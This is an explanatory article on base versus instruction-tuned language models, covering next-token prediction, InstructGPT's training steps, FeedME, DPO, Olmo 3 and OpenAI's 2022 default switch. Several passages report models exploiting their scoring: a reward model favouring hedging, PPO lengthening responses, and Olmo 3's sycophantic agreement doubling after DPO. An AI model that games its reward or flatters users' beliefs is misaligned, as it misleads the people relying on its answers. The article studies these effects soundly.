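# Base and instruction-tuned language models, and what changed when OpenAI switched its default in 2022

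## What is a base language model, and why does it respond to a request differently?

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI changed the default language models on its API, the paid service that lets other companies' software send text to OpenAI's models and get text back. It replaced the GPT-3 models, which continue whatever text they receive, with the InstructGPT models, which follow the instructions in it. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced the change.

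GPT-3 is a base model, a language model that has only been through pretraining. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a huge body of text. OpenAI made InstructGPT, an instruction-tuned model, by training GPT-3 further on examples and ratings of good responses. The two models have the same architecture and generate text in the same way, so the difference in their behaviour must come from the probabilities they assign to each possible next piece of text.

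### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. For any stretch of text it computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next:

p(next token | text so far)

The bar means "given". The AI researcher Murray Shanahan, quoted in Willison (2023), uses the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was". Shanahan points out that someone who types this is, strictly, asking which words are most likely to follow it in the vast body of public English text, not who walked on the Moon first. "Neil Armstrong" is a good reply to both questions, which is why they are so easy to confuse.

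Pretraining needs no human grading, because the text contains the right answers. At each position, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next in the source and computes a penalty of −log p(actual next token). The penalty is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. Training adjusts the model's parameters (175 billion numbers in the largest GPT-3) to lower the average penalty. Truth and usefulness affect the penalty only indirectly, because putting more probability on an answer lowers the penalty where the original author went on to give that answer and raises it everywhere else.

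A program produces text by sampling. It draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, has the model compute new probabilities, and draws again. A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws less likely tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, these become about 78%, 20% and 2% at T = 0.5, and about 47%, 33% and 19% at T = 2. At T = 0, by convention, the program always takes the most likely token. At any higher temperature, the same prompt can lead to quite different texts on different runs.

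### The prompt as the start of a document

A base model is pretrained on documents such as books, news articles, blog posts, comment threads and computer code. It has no separate channel for requests, so it continues whatever a user types as if it were the opening of a document, producing text that would plausibly come next.

OpenAI illustrated its announcement with the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued it with four more requests, to explain the theory of gravity, the theory of relativity, the big bang and evolution to a 6 year old. InstructGPT answered in one sentence, saying that people flew to the moon, photographed what was there and sent the pictures home for everyone to look at.

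GPT-3's output is odd as a reply and rather good as a continuation. It keeps the verb, the child's age and the level of topic, and the line about relativity even keeps "in a few sentences". A bare request, with nobody asking and nobody addressed, looks a lot like one line from a list of exercises, and the next line of such a list is another exercise. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave much the same explanation to the news site Axios: GPT-3 was completing a pattern as if the prompt were "text on a random webpage". (Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* adds that GPT-3 might explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, which gets the example wrong. The output explains nothing.)

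*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, gives more examples. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments, also in French. When asked what a list in a few lines of code was for, it wrote four options labelled A to D, as in a quiz. When asked "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?", it wrote another question about socks, a mock-mystical answer, and a further question. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate a point but did not select among the outputs, and they note that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time.

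### A weighted mixture of documents

That "half the time" fits an account in which several kinds of document compete to explain the prompt. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, put it in a formula. Write "concept" for the hidden kind of document that the prompt might belong to. Then, for a finite number of kinds,

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

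where the sum runs over all the concepts. Each kind of document has its own likely continuations, and each counts in proportion to how probable that kind is, given the prompt.

Here is the moon-landing request worked through with invented numbers. Suppose that only three kinds of document could contain it.

| Kind of document | Weight, given the bare request | Chance that an explanation comes next | Weight, given a "Q: ... A:" frame |
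|---|---|---|---|
| List of exercises | 60% | 2% | 7% |
| Forum thread | 25% | 30% | 6% |
| Page of questions and answers | 15% | 90% | 87% |

With the bare request, the chance of an explanation is 0.60 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.90, or about 22%. If another request comes next 95% of the time in exercise lists, 10% in forums and 5% on question-and-answer pages, the overall chance of one is about 60%. So most samples look like GPT-3's output in the announcement.

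Adding "Q:" before the request and "A:" after it changes how likely each type of page is. If this layout appears in 1% of exercise lists, 2% of forum threads and 50% of question-and-answer pages, multiplying each old weight by the matching percentage gives 0.006, 0.005 and 0.075. Dividing these by their total gives the last column of the table. The chance of an explanation rises to about 80%, without counting the fact that even on an exercise sheet, the text after "A:" is more likely to be an answer than a new exercise. The labels make the question-and-answer reading of the prompt far more probable without changing the model's parameters.

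Xie and colleagues proved their results for an idealised case, in which a mixture of simple random processes generates every document and the model has learned that mixture exactly. Real web text is much messier, so the formula is best taken as a description of how outputs respond to prompts. Researchers still use it that way. For example, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) starts from the same sum over concepts, which the model learned in pretraining and the prompt evokes.

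The weights also depend on what was on the web when developers collected the training text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats davinci-002, a later OpenAI base model, as relatively "clean" because newer base models such as Llama and Mistral may have been trained on the outputs of other language models. Such text contains many requests followed directly by helpful answers. A recent base model would therefore probably answer the bare moon-landing request more often than GPT-3 did, even without instruction tuning.

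### Steering with examples

A few-shot prompt specifies the task more fully by showing several worked examples before the case to be solved. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested the model with an instruction alone (zero-shot), with one example (one-shot), and with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). Their sample prompt, reprinted in *The Prompt Report* (2024), starts with "Translate English to French:", gives examples such as "sea otter => loutre de mer", and ends with "cheese =>" for the model to complete. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot, with the same parameters each time.

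In the mixture picture, each example multiplies the odds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that exercise lists start out four times as probable as question-and-answer pages, and that each worked example is ten times as likely to appear on a question-and-answer page as in an exercise list. After one example, the odds are 10 to 4 in favour of question-and-answer pages. After three, they are 250 to 1. Xie and colleagues prove a similar result. When the right concept is distinct enough from the others, the weight of each of the others shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate.

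If examples mostly serve to identify the task, a well-chosen prompt format should work as well without them. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested this on French-to-English translation, using BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. On Curie, a mid-sized GPT-3 model, their re-run of the original GPT-3 paper's prompt scored 18.7 with no examples and 27.9 with ten. A simpler format, with "French:" before the sentence and "English:" before a blank, scored 33.3 with no examples. Adding one example to that format lowered the score to 27.6, because GPT-3 tended to treat the example and the test sentence as one continuing story.

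The result is suggestive but not decisive. It covers only one task, and on the smaller Babbage model the bare layout scored 23.5, below the ten-example prompt's 25.1. A more elaborate prompt about a "masterful French translator" was needed to reach 26.5. OpenAI reported a score of 38.3 with 64 examples, on a model that was probably the same size as Curie, which is higher than any score Reynolds and McDonell got. Still, nobody can learn French from ten sentence pairs, so the model must already have had the ability to translate, and much of the prompt's effect was to call up that ability.

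People who used GPT-3 before 2022 therefore wrote the opening of a text for the model to continue. Ouyang and colleagues list typical prompts, made up but modelled on real ones. A customer using an early InstructGPT model would write "Summarize this for a second-grade student:" and paste in the text. A customer using GPT-3 would write that their second grader had asked what a passage meant, paste in the passage, and end with "I rephrased it for him in plain terms that a second grader could understand:". Almost nothing can follow that colon except a simple summary. Reynolds and McDonell recommend this kind of prompt, which fits the wanted continuation and rules out unwanted ones.

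A base model can also serve as a usable chatbot if its prompt is written as a conversation. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how researchers in 2021 put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's message and let a base model write the assistant's next turn. The model was still only predicting text, and the most likely continuation of such a transcript is a helpful reply.

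### What a base model is good at

A base model can continue a text in almost any style or voice, because its training text contains almost every style and voice. Reynolds and McDonell warn against picturing a single writer behind the output, because the probabilities cover the ways any person might have continued the prompt. So the model continues a legal brief with more legal brief and an angry comment with an angry reply. Marks and colleagues give the example of a short office story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. In it, Linda asks David for a reference, and David, who wants the same job, writes a lukewarm one. To continue such a story well, a model has to keep track of what each character wants and knows.

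Some researchers want a model that writes the user's side of a conversation. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions at this task. The instruction-tuned models have to be told to play the user. The base models receive only the dialogue so far, because the next turn in the transcript is already the user's.

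A base model that "ignored my question" has therefore still done what it was trained to do. If the moon-landing line had come from a list of exercises, a model that put most of its probability on an explanation would have been penalized more than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token on a webpage is a different goal from following the user's instructions helpfully and safely.

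Not every bad output can be excused this way. When Ouyang and colleagues asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, GPT-3 answered the question, but wrongly, saying that the ball bounces off because a pumpkin is a strong magnet. Even that might be a fair continuation of a joke page, and the researchers caution that they had not prompted GPT-3 into a question-answering mode. But wrong answers and missing answers need different remedies. Reynolds and McDonell noticed that many of GPT-3's zero-shot translation failures were not attempts at translation. The model instead wrote another French sentence, or a row of blanks as if for a student to fill in. They urged benchmark makers to report scores both with and without such cases, and suspected that excluding them would mostly close the gap between zero-shot and 64-shot prompting, though they did not test this.

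### Making the shift permanent

A frame works only while it is in the prompt, so every request has to include it. It also takes up space, and GPT-3 had only 2,048 tokens for the prompt and output together. Further training moves the same preference into the model's parameters. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes the simplest version. Base models may respond to a question with more questions because their training text may contain lists of questions. Training them on text in which answers follow questions teaches them to complete a question by answering it.

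In the invented example, suppose this training moves the weights for the bare request from 60, 25 and 15% to 2, 3 and 95%. The chance of an explanation then rises from 22% to about 86%, even without "Q:" or "A:" in the prompt. OpenAI trained GPT-3 this way, first with supervised fine-tuning on example responses and then with RLHF, which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Besides changing these weights, both methods can change what the model writes *within* each kind of document.

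## How is a base model trained to follow instructions?

Ouyang and colleagues made InstructGPT from GPT-3 in three steps. They hired people, called labellers, to write good responses to a set of prompts, and trained GPT-3 on those responses. They then had labellers rank several outputs for the same prompt, and trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses that the reward model scores highly. For the largest model, the reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, under 2% of the 3,640 that went into pretraining GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second, kept up for a day.)

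### The labellers and their prompts

OpenAI hired about 40 contract labellers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates had to flag sensitive text, rank model outputs and write responses to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgements and an average mark of 6 out of 7 for the written responses. Of the 19 labellers who later answered a voluntary survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%). Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time when comparing outputs. To save money, the researchers had only one person judge most comparisons.

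OpenAI needed instructions to train on, but customers rarely sent any to GPT-3 because it did not follow them. Labellers therefore wrote the first prompts. Some were tasks they made up freely, some were an instruction with several worked examples, and some were based on uses that companies had described when they applied for access to the API. OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT model on this material and released it in beta in early 2021. Customers who tried it in the Playground, a web page for testing models, typed real instructions and saw a recurring notice that OpenAI might train on what they typed. The researchers took most of their later prompts from the Playground. They removed personal information and near-duplicates from the training prompts and used at most 200 prompts per customer.

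| Training step | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Total | What labellers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A written response |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Some of the 11,295 labeller prompts share the same instruction. When a labeller wrote an instruction with several worked examples, the researchers made several prompts from it by choosing different examples each time. Customers' prompts were closer to real use. In the reward-model data, 46% of them asked for open-ended writing such as a story or an advert, 12% asked general questions and 11% asked for ideas. Over 96% of the whole dataset was in English.

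Labellers also needed a rule for cases where a helpful response might be false or harmful. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because these were what the researchers said they really cared about. The instructions differed because a model that puts harmlessness first has to refuse some requests, and which ones it should refuse depends on the application. For example, toxic text is harmful in a customer-service chatbot but useful to someone building a toxicity filter. A model trained to refuse might also start refusing innocent requests. The researchers left this problem for later work and acknowledge that, as a result, InstructGPT in most cases follows an instruction even when doing so could cause harm.

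### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same penalty as pretraining, but each training text is a prompt followed by a labeller's response. For example, training makes the words of a labeller's explanation more probable after the moon-landing request. The responses were mostly short, with a median of 18 tokens on labeller-written prompts and 39 on customers' prompts.

Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on this data for 16 passes. It was overfitting after the first, as further training increased its penalty on responses it had not trained on. Yet labellers preferred the outputs of models trained for longer. The two measures can disagree because the penalty is based on how well the model predicts one labeller's wording, and there are many good ways to explain the moon landing. A model can therefore get worse at predicting that wording while its own explanations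 improve. The researchers chose their final SFT model by its reward-model score rather than by the penalty.

### The reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Its training data came from labellers, who ranked between 4 and 9 outputs for each prompt. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 outputs give 6 comparisons and 9 give 36. The 33,207 prompts therefore produced between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus the ties, which the researchers dropped.

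For each pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where x is the prompt, y_w the response that the labeller preferred, y_l the other response, and r the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference in scores into a predicted probability that a labeller prefers y_w. If the preferred response scores 1.2 and the other 0.2, the difference is 1.0, the predicted probability is 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeller had preferred the other response, the loss would be −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Equal scores give 0.69.

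The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers shifted all the scores so that the responses the labellers had written scored zero on average.

Pairs from the same ranking overlap, since each of the K outputs appears in up to K − 1 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model trained on the same outputs repeatedly and overfitted within one pass through the data. They fixed this by averaging the loss over all the pairs from a prompt and making one update. This also took less computation, because the model had to score each output only once.

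The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the language model had 175 billion. A larger reward model could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable and the next step would have needed much more compute. In a test that split the labellers into five groups, reward models predicted the preferences of labellers whose data they were trained on 72% of the time, and those of other labellers 70% of the time. Both figures are close to the rate at which labellers agreed with one another. The next step trains the language model to raise the reward model's score, even though that score favours the response the labeller liked less in more than a quarter of pairs.

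### Reinforcement learning with PPO

For this step the researchers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The training program picks a customer's prompt, the language model writes a response, and the reward model scores it. Another 6-billion-parameter model, the value function, estimates the expected score. PPO raises the probability of the response's tokens if the score is above the estimate and lowers it if the score is below. PPO also limits each update. Once a token's probability has moved about 20% from its value when the model wrote the response, moving it further in the same direction doesn't improve the training objective. Ouyang and colleagues trained on 256,000 responses this way, about eight for each prompt.

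The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π_RL(x′) ]

Here π_RL(y | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the response y, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the SFT model assigns to it. E is an average over customers' prompts and the model's own responses in the reward term, and over passages x′ of pretraining text in the γ term.

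The reward r(x, y) pushes the model towards responses that score well. The term with β, which was set to 0.02, is the KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model. The training program calculates it token by token. If the SFT model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the model in training gives it 0.6, the penalty is 0.02 × log(0.6/0.2) = 0.02 × 1.10, or about 0.022. That is small for one token, but if the probability has tripled for every token in a 50-token response, the total is 1.1, which cancels out a lead of 1.0 in the reward. A token that has become less likely reduces the total slightly, but the penalty averaged over the model's own responses is never negative.

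The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, most of which came from SFT models. A response unlike that data may score well because of an error in the reward model. When the researchers varied β, labellers gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty and to models trained with β = 2. Values around 0.01 to 0.02 worked best.

Even so, a β of 0.02 leaves a lot of room to move. Leaving out the part with γ, the model that maximises the objective exactly is

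π*(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

so if one response scores 0.1 higher than another, its relative probability goes up by a factor of e^5, or about 148. Yet by the reward model's own reckoning, a lead of 0.1 means that a labeller would prefer that response only 52.5% of the time. Training for a limited number of steps need not reach this optimum, but it pulls the model that way, and a faint preference among labellers can become a strong habit in the model.

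The γ term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text. The researchers added it because reinforcement learning alone lowered the model's scores on several standard language tests, a loss they call an alignment tax. They used eight passages of pretraining text for every response and set γ to 27.8. They call this version PPO-ptx, and it is what "InstructGPT" normally means in their paper.

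OpenAI also tried a simpler remedy, a stronger KL penalty, on its 1.3-billion-parameter model. Even with the penalty's coefficient, β, at 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, the model did not fully recover on two reading-comprehension tests, and its reward dropped sharply. This is probably because the penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts. It does not directly limit how the model's predictions change for other kinds of text, whereas the pretraining term does act on such text.

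### FeedME

OpenAI also used a simpler method, called FeedME, to train several of its API models, including those that became the default in January 2022. FeedME is supervised fine-tuning on responses that people wrote and on model outputs that labellers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* contrasts this method, used for davinci-002, with the PPO training used for its successor, davinci-003.

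FeedME uses human ratings but needs no reward model. It discards every output rated below the top mark, so neither an output rated 6 nor one rated 1 affects training. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those earlier models had been trained with reinforcement learning, a model trained with FeedME could have picked up their habits by imitating their outputs.

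### FLAN and T0

In 2021, two research groups trained models to follow instructions without hiring anyone to write or rank responses. They used existing datasets that had been built to test language software and already contained correct answers. For *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues took 62 of these datasets and wrote ten instruction templates for each. Up to three templates reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a review was positive. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, they listed the options at the end of the prompt. They then fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter base model on the reformatted data and called the resulting model FLAN.

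To test whether the model had learned to follow instructions in general, the researchers sorted the datasets into twelve groups by type of task and tested each model on a type left out of its training. They also trained two versions on the same inputs and answers, one without instructions and one with only the names of the task and dataset in front of each input. Both did substantially worse on the unseen types of task, so the instructions themselves made a difference beyond practice at many tasks.

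Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, asked other researchers to contribute templates. Thirty-six people at 24 institutions took part, and the collection grew to 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. One type of dataset pairs a premise with a hypothesis and records whether the hypothesis follows. A template for it might read "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", with "yes", "maybe" or "no" as the answer. The researchers encouraged contributors to vary their wording, and training on more templates per dataset made the resulting 11-billion-parameter model, T0, less sensitive to a task's wording.

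These datasets are easy to reuse and score, but they cover a narrow part of what people ask for. Ouyang and colleagues estimate that classification and question answering made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers did with its models, against 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming. They offer this as one reason why their labellers rated GPT-3 lower after training on FLAN or T0 data than after training on responses the labellers had written.

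### Imitating responses and seeking a high score

SFT, FeedME, FLAN and T0 all teach a model to imitate a fixed set of responses. The model learns whatever those responses have in common, including patterns no one intended. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) gives an example from OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Some of its fine-tuning prompts mentioned a date cutoff. After training on them, the model made up a cutoff date and began responses with "As an AI language model...". The developers removed those prompts from a later version of the data.

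In PPO, the model generates its own responses instead of copying fixed ones, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The model can end up with better responses than any labeller wrote, but it can also exploit quirks in the scoring. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed several unpredictable factors. In fact, the pumpkin would very likely explode. The researchers had told labellers to reward honest uncertainty, and they suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging in general.

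PPO may also make a model's responses longer. Scale AI had davinci-002 and the PPO-trained davinci-003 summarise the openings of 60 Wikipedia articles, and davinci-003's summaries were about 65% longer. When asked for a single sentence, davinci-003 averaged 42 words and davinci-002 averaged 23. The two models may differ in other ways too, so this comparison cannot show that PPO caused the difference in length.

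FeedME and PPO can amplify the same preference by very different amounts. Suppose a model writes long and short summaries equally often, and labellers give top marks to 40% of the long ones and 20% of the short ones. Two-thirds of the summaries that pass FeedME's filter are then long, so a model that imitates them perfectly will write long ones two-thirds of the time. Now suppose a reward model scores every long summary 0.1 higher than every short one. By the formula above, a model that fully maximised the PPO objective would write long summaries more than 99% of the time.

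### Recipes since InstructGPT

Tülu 3, an openly published recipe that OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 largely follow, still begins with supervised fine-tuning. After that it uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model. DPO rests on the formula for π* above. Solved for the reward, the formula gives β log(π*(y | x)/π_SFT(y | x)) plus an amount that depends only on the prompt, and that amount cancels out when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting this into the reward model's loss gives

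loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w | x)/π_SFT(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_SFT(y_l | x)] )

where π is the model in training. The loss falls when π raises the probability of the preferred response, relative to the SFT model, by more than that of the rejected one.

The recipe ends with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the recipe in full, so it can be compared directly with InstructGPT.

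| | InstructGPT (2022) | Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for supervised fine-tuning | 13,000 | 2.15 million |
| Who wrote the responses | Labellers | Mostly other language models |
| Preference data | Labellers' rankings for 33,000 prompts | 260,000 pairs, chosen by rule or by a language model |
| Method for using preferences | Reward model, then PPO | DPO |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | 31,000 | 172,000 |
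| Source of the score | Reward model | Automatic checks and a language-model judge |
| KL penalty in reinforcement learning | β = 0.02 | None |

For many of the Olmo 3 preference pairs, the developers took the preferred response from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller relative, Qwen3 0.6B, without having individual responses judged. One 7-billion-parameter Olmo model already averaged 70.3 on a set of reasoning and other tests. More supervised fine-tuning on the large model's responses lowered that average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the model had already trained on better responses than the large model's, but could still learn from the contrast between strong and weak ones.

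Training on pairs like these also has side effects. Larger models write longer responses, so DPO teaches the model to write longer responses as well as better ones. To limit this, the developers capped the difference in length at 100 tokens in the chat pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with what a user believes) also more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning.

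In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, a program compares answers to mathematics problems with a reference answer, runs code against test cases, and checks whether responses meet constraints stated in the prompt. A language model scores ordinary chat responses between 0 and 1. The model being trained writes several responses to each prompt, and training compares each response's score with the group's average instead of using a value function. If one of four responses is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct response counts as +0.75 and the others as −0.25.

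Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL penalty, as other developers had done, and report that this did not make the model over-optimise its score. When they trained only on checkable constraints, the model got better at meeting them but its chat scores fell. Mixing in other tasks, including chat scored by the language-model judge, prevented that drop.

Developers also reorder or skip steps. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares several open models, including Apertus 1.5, which goes through reinforcement learning before DPO, and the RL-Zero version of Olmo 3, which goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 also has a "Think" version that writes out its reasoning before answering. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the Think version's supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by two other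 models, and the Instruct version starts from that fine-tuned model.

The older methods are still in use. About 90,000 of the prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct's supervised fine-tuning come from the FLAN collection. Developers now also add some instruction data late in the base model's own training, so Olmo 3's base model has already been trained on many requests followed by answers before post-training begins.

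Developers now also use these methods to shape a model's manner. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this character training and says Anthropic first used it on the Claude 3 models. The developers describe a trait, such as curiosity. The model then writes example user messages to which the trait is relevant, answers them, and ranks its answers by how well they show the trait. These rankings replace the labellers' rankings in further training. Lambert writes that, as of mid-2026, researchers had published little about how this training affects a model.

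## Which models became the default in 2022, and what happened to the base models?

In the paper by Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT normally means a model trained with PPO. OpenAI also used the name for an API product line, in which it trained different models with SFT, FeedME or PPO. The models that became the default in January 2022 were trained with FeedME, but few people outside the company knew this until the end of that year.

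### The models in order

In June 2020, OpenAI opened its Completions API, which takes a free-form text prompt and returns a continuation. Customers could choose among four sizes of GPT-3, called ada, babbage, curie and davinci. The largest, davinci, had 175 billion parameters, and most of the later models took its name.

| Model | Available from | Base model | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
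| davinci | June 2020 | (is a base model) | None |
| davinci-instruct-beta | January 2021 | davinci | SFT |
| text-davinci-001 | Default from 27 January 2022 | davinci | FeedME |
| code-davinci-002 | 15 March 2022 | (is a base model) | None |
| text-davinci-002 | 15 March 2022 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | code-davinci-002, by way of text-davinci-002 | PPO |
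| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | A model from the GPT-3.5 series | RLHF |

Most of the entries on training come originally from a "model index for researchers" that OpenAI published in late 2022 and has since taken offline, though other works preserve parts of it. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses it to draw a family tree of the models, and *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reprints the entries for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

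The row for davinci-instruct-beta is the least certain. Its SFT label comes from a Chinese copy of the index on cfanz.cn, which has at least one mistake. The copy gives the last quarter of 2021 as the start of the GPT-3.5 series' training, but in the English wording, quoted on scuttle.klotz.me, the series was trained on text and code from before that quarter. The row's date is also partly inferred, because OpenAI dated an early InstructGPT deployment to January 2021 but did not name the model.

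Three models have names that end in "davinci-002". The base model code-davinci-002 and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 both date from March 2022. The third, davinci-002, is a base model that OpenAI released in August 2023 to replace davinci. Scale AI's comparison of summaries, described above, adds to the confusion by shortening text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 to "davinci-002" and "davinci-003".

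### What "default" meant

API requests can specify a model, so the new default did not remove access to GPT-3. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reported on the day of the switch that customers could still choose it. Requests for davinci still reached the original base model until January 2024. The new default probably mattered most to people who had not picked a model, such as newcomers.

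The base models cost the same as their instruction-tuned versions when OpenAI announced the retirement of both in 2023, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. For example, davinci and text-davinci-001 both cost $20 per million tokens. But OpenAI steered customers away from base models. In January 2022 it told them that InstructGPT was much better at following instructions. Later, on its *davinci-002* page, OpenAI noted that base models "are not trained with instruction following" and that most customers should use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

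Some press reports got the size of the new default wrong. Kahn described InstructGPT as "a much smaller piece of software" than GPT-3, with about 1.5 billion variables against 175 billion. The error probably came from a result in OpenAI's announcement, that labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and used the smallest to show how much the training could achieve.

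The first InstructGPT default on the API came in four sizes, from text-ada-001 up to text-davinci-001. Ye and colleagues list the 175-billion-parameter davinci as the base of text-davinci-001. The prices are consistent with this, since text-babbage-001, whose base has 1.3 billion parameters, cost $0.50 per million tokens, a fortieth of the price of text-davinci-001. A customer who moved from davinci to text-davinci-001 therefore got a model of the same size with different training.

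### RLHF in the announcement, FeedME on the API

In its announcement, OpenAI called RLHF its "core technique" for training InstructGPT and described the three steps of demonstrations, reward model and PPO. But in a footnote to the sentence about the new default, it said the models on the API were "updated versions" trained on the same human feedback data using a "similar but slightly different training method", which it would describe in a later publication.

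Most readers relied on the main text. InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces InstructGPT Language Model to Follow Human Instructions* (2022) told software developers that OpenAI had used RLHF to fine-tune GPT-3 and that the result was the new default. Axios described the training more vaguely, reporting that people had annotated and rated the models' responses, which is also true of FeedME.

Researchers made the same mistake. In 2022 a pseudonymous researcher known as janus published a widely read post about text-davinci-002, which tended to give nearly the same output each time, and named RLHF as the cause in the title. By janus's account, dozens of people had discussed this behaviour with janus over several months, and none had questioned the explanation. After several well-placed sources told janus that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF, janus changed the title and added a correction at the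 top. It quoted OpenAI's footnote, which had been public since January but which janus had found only that day.

OpenAI published an index soon afterwards that settled the question. It listed text-davinci-001, text-curie-001, text-babbage-001 and text-davinci-002 as FeedME models, and text-davinci-003 as a PPO model. It gave no method for text-ada-001. According to the cfanz.cn copy of the index, the SFT and PPO models were trained similarly to those in the InstructGPT paper. For the FeedME models, OpenAI instead distilled the best completions from all of its models.

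The name "RLHF" was wrong for the default models because FeedME, the method used to train them, relies on people's ratings but not on reinforcement learning. The results that OpenAI published alongside the switch came from the paper's models, while customers received updated models with different training. These results are therefore good evidence of what RLHF did to GPT-3, but weaker evidence of what a customer gained by moving from davinci to text-davinci-001. In the davinci line, the index lists PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, only from text-davinci-003 onwards, ten months after the announcement.

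Even with the correction, RLHF could still have contributed indirectly to the behaviour that janus described, since text-davinci-002 may have imitated outputs from models trained with RLHF. OpenAI has not published enough about the FeedME data to show whether it did.

### Two changes at once

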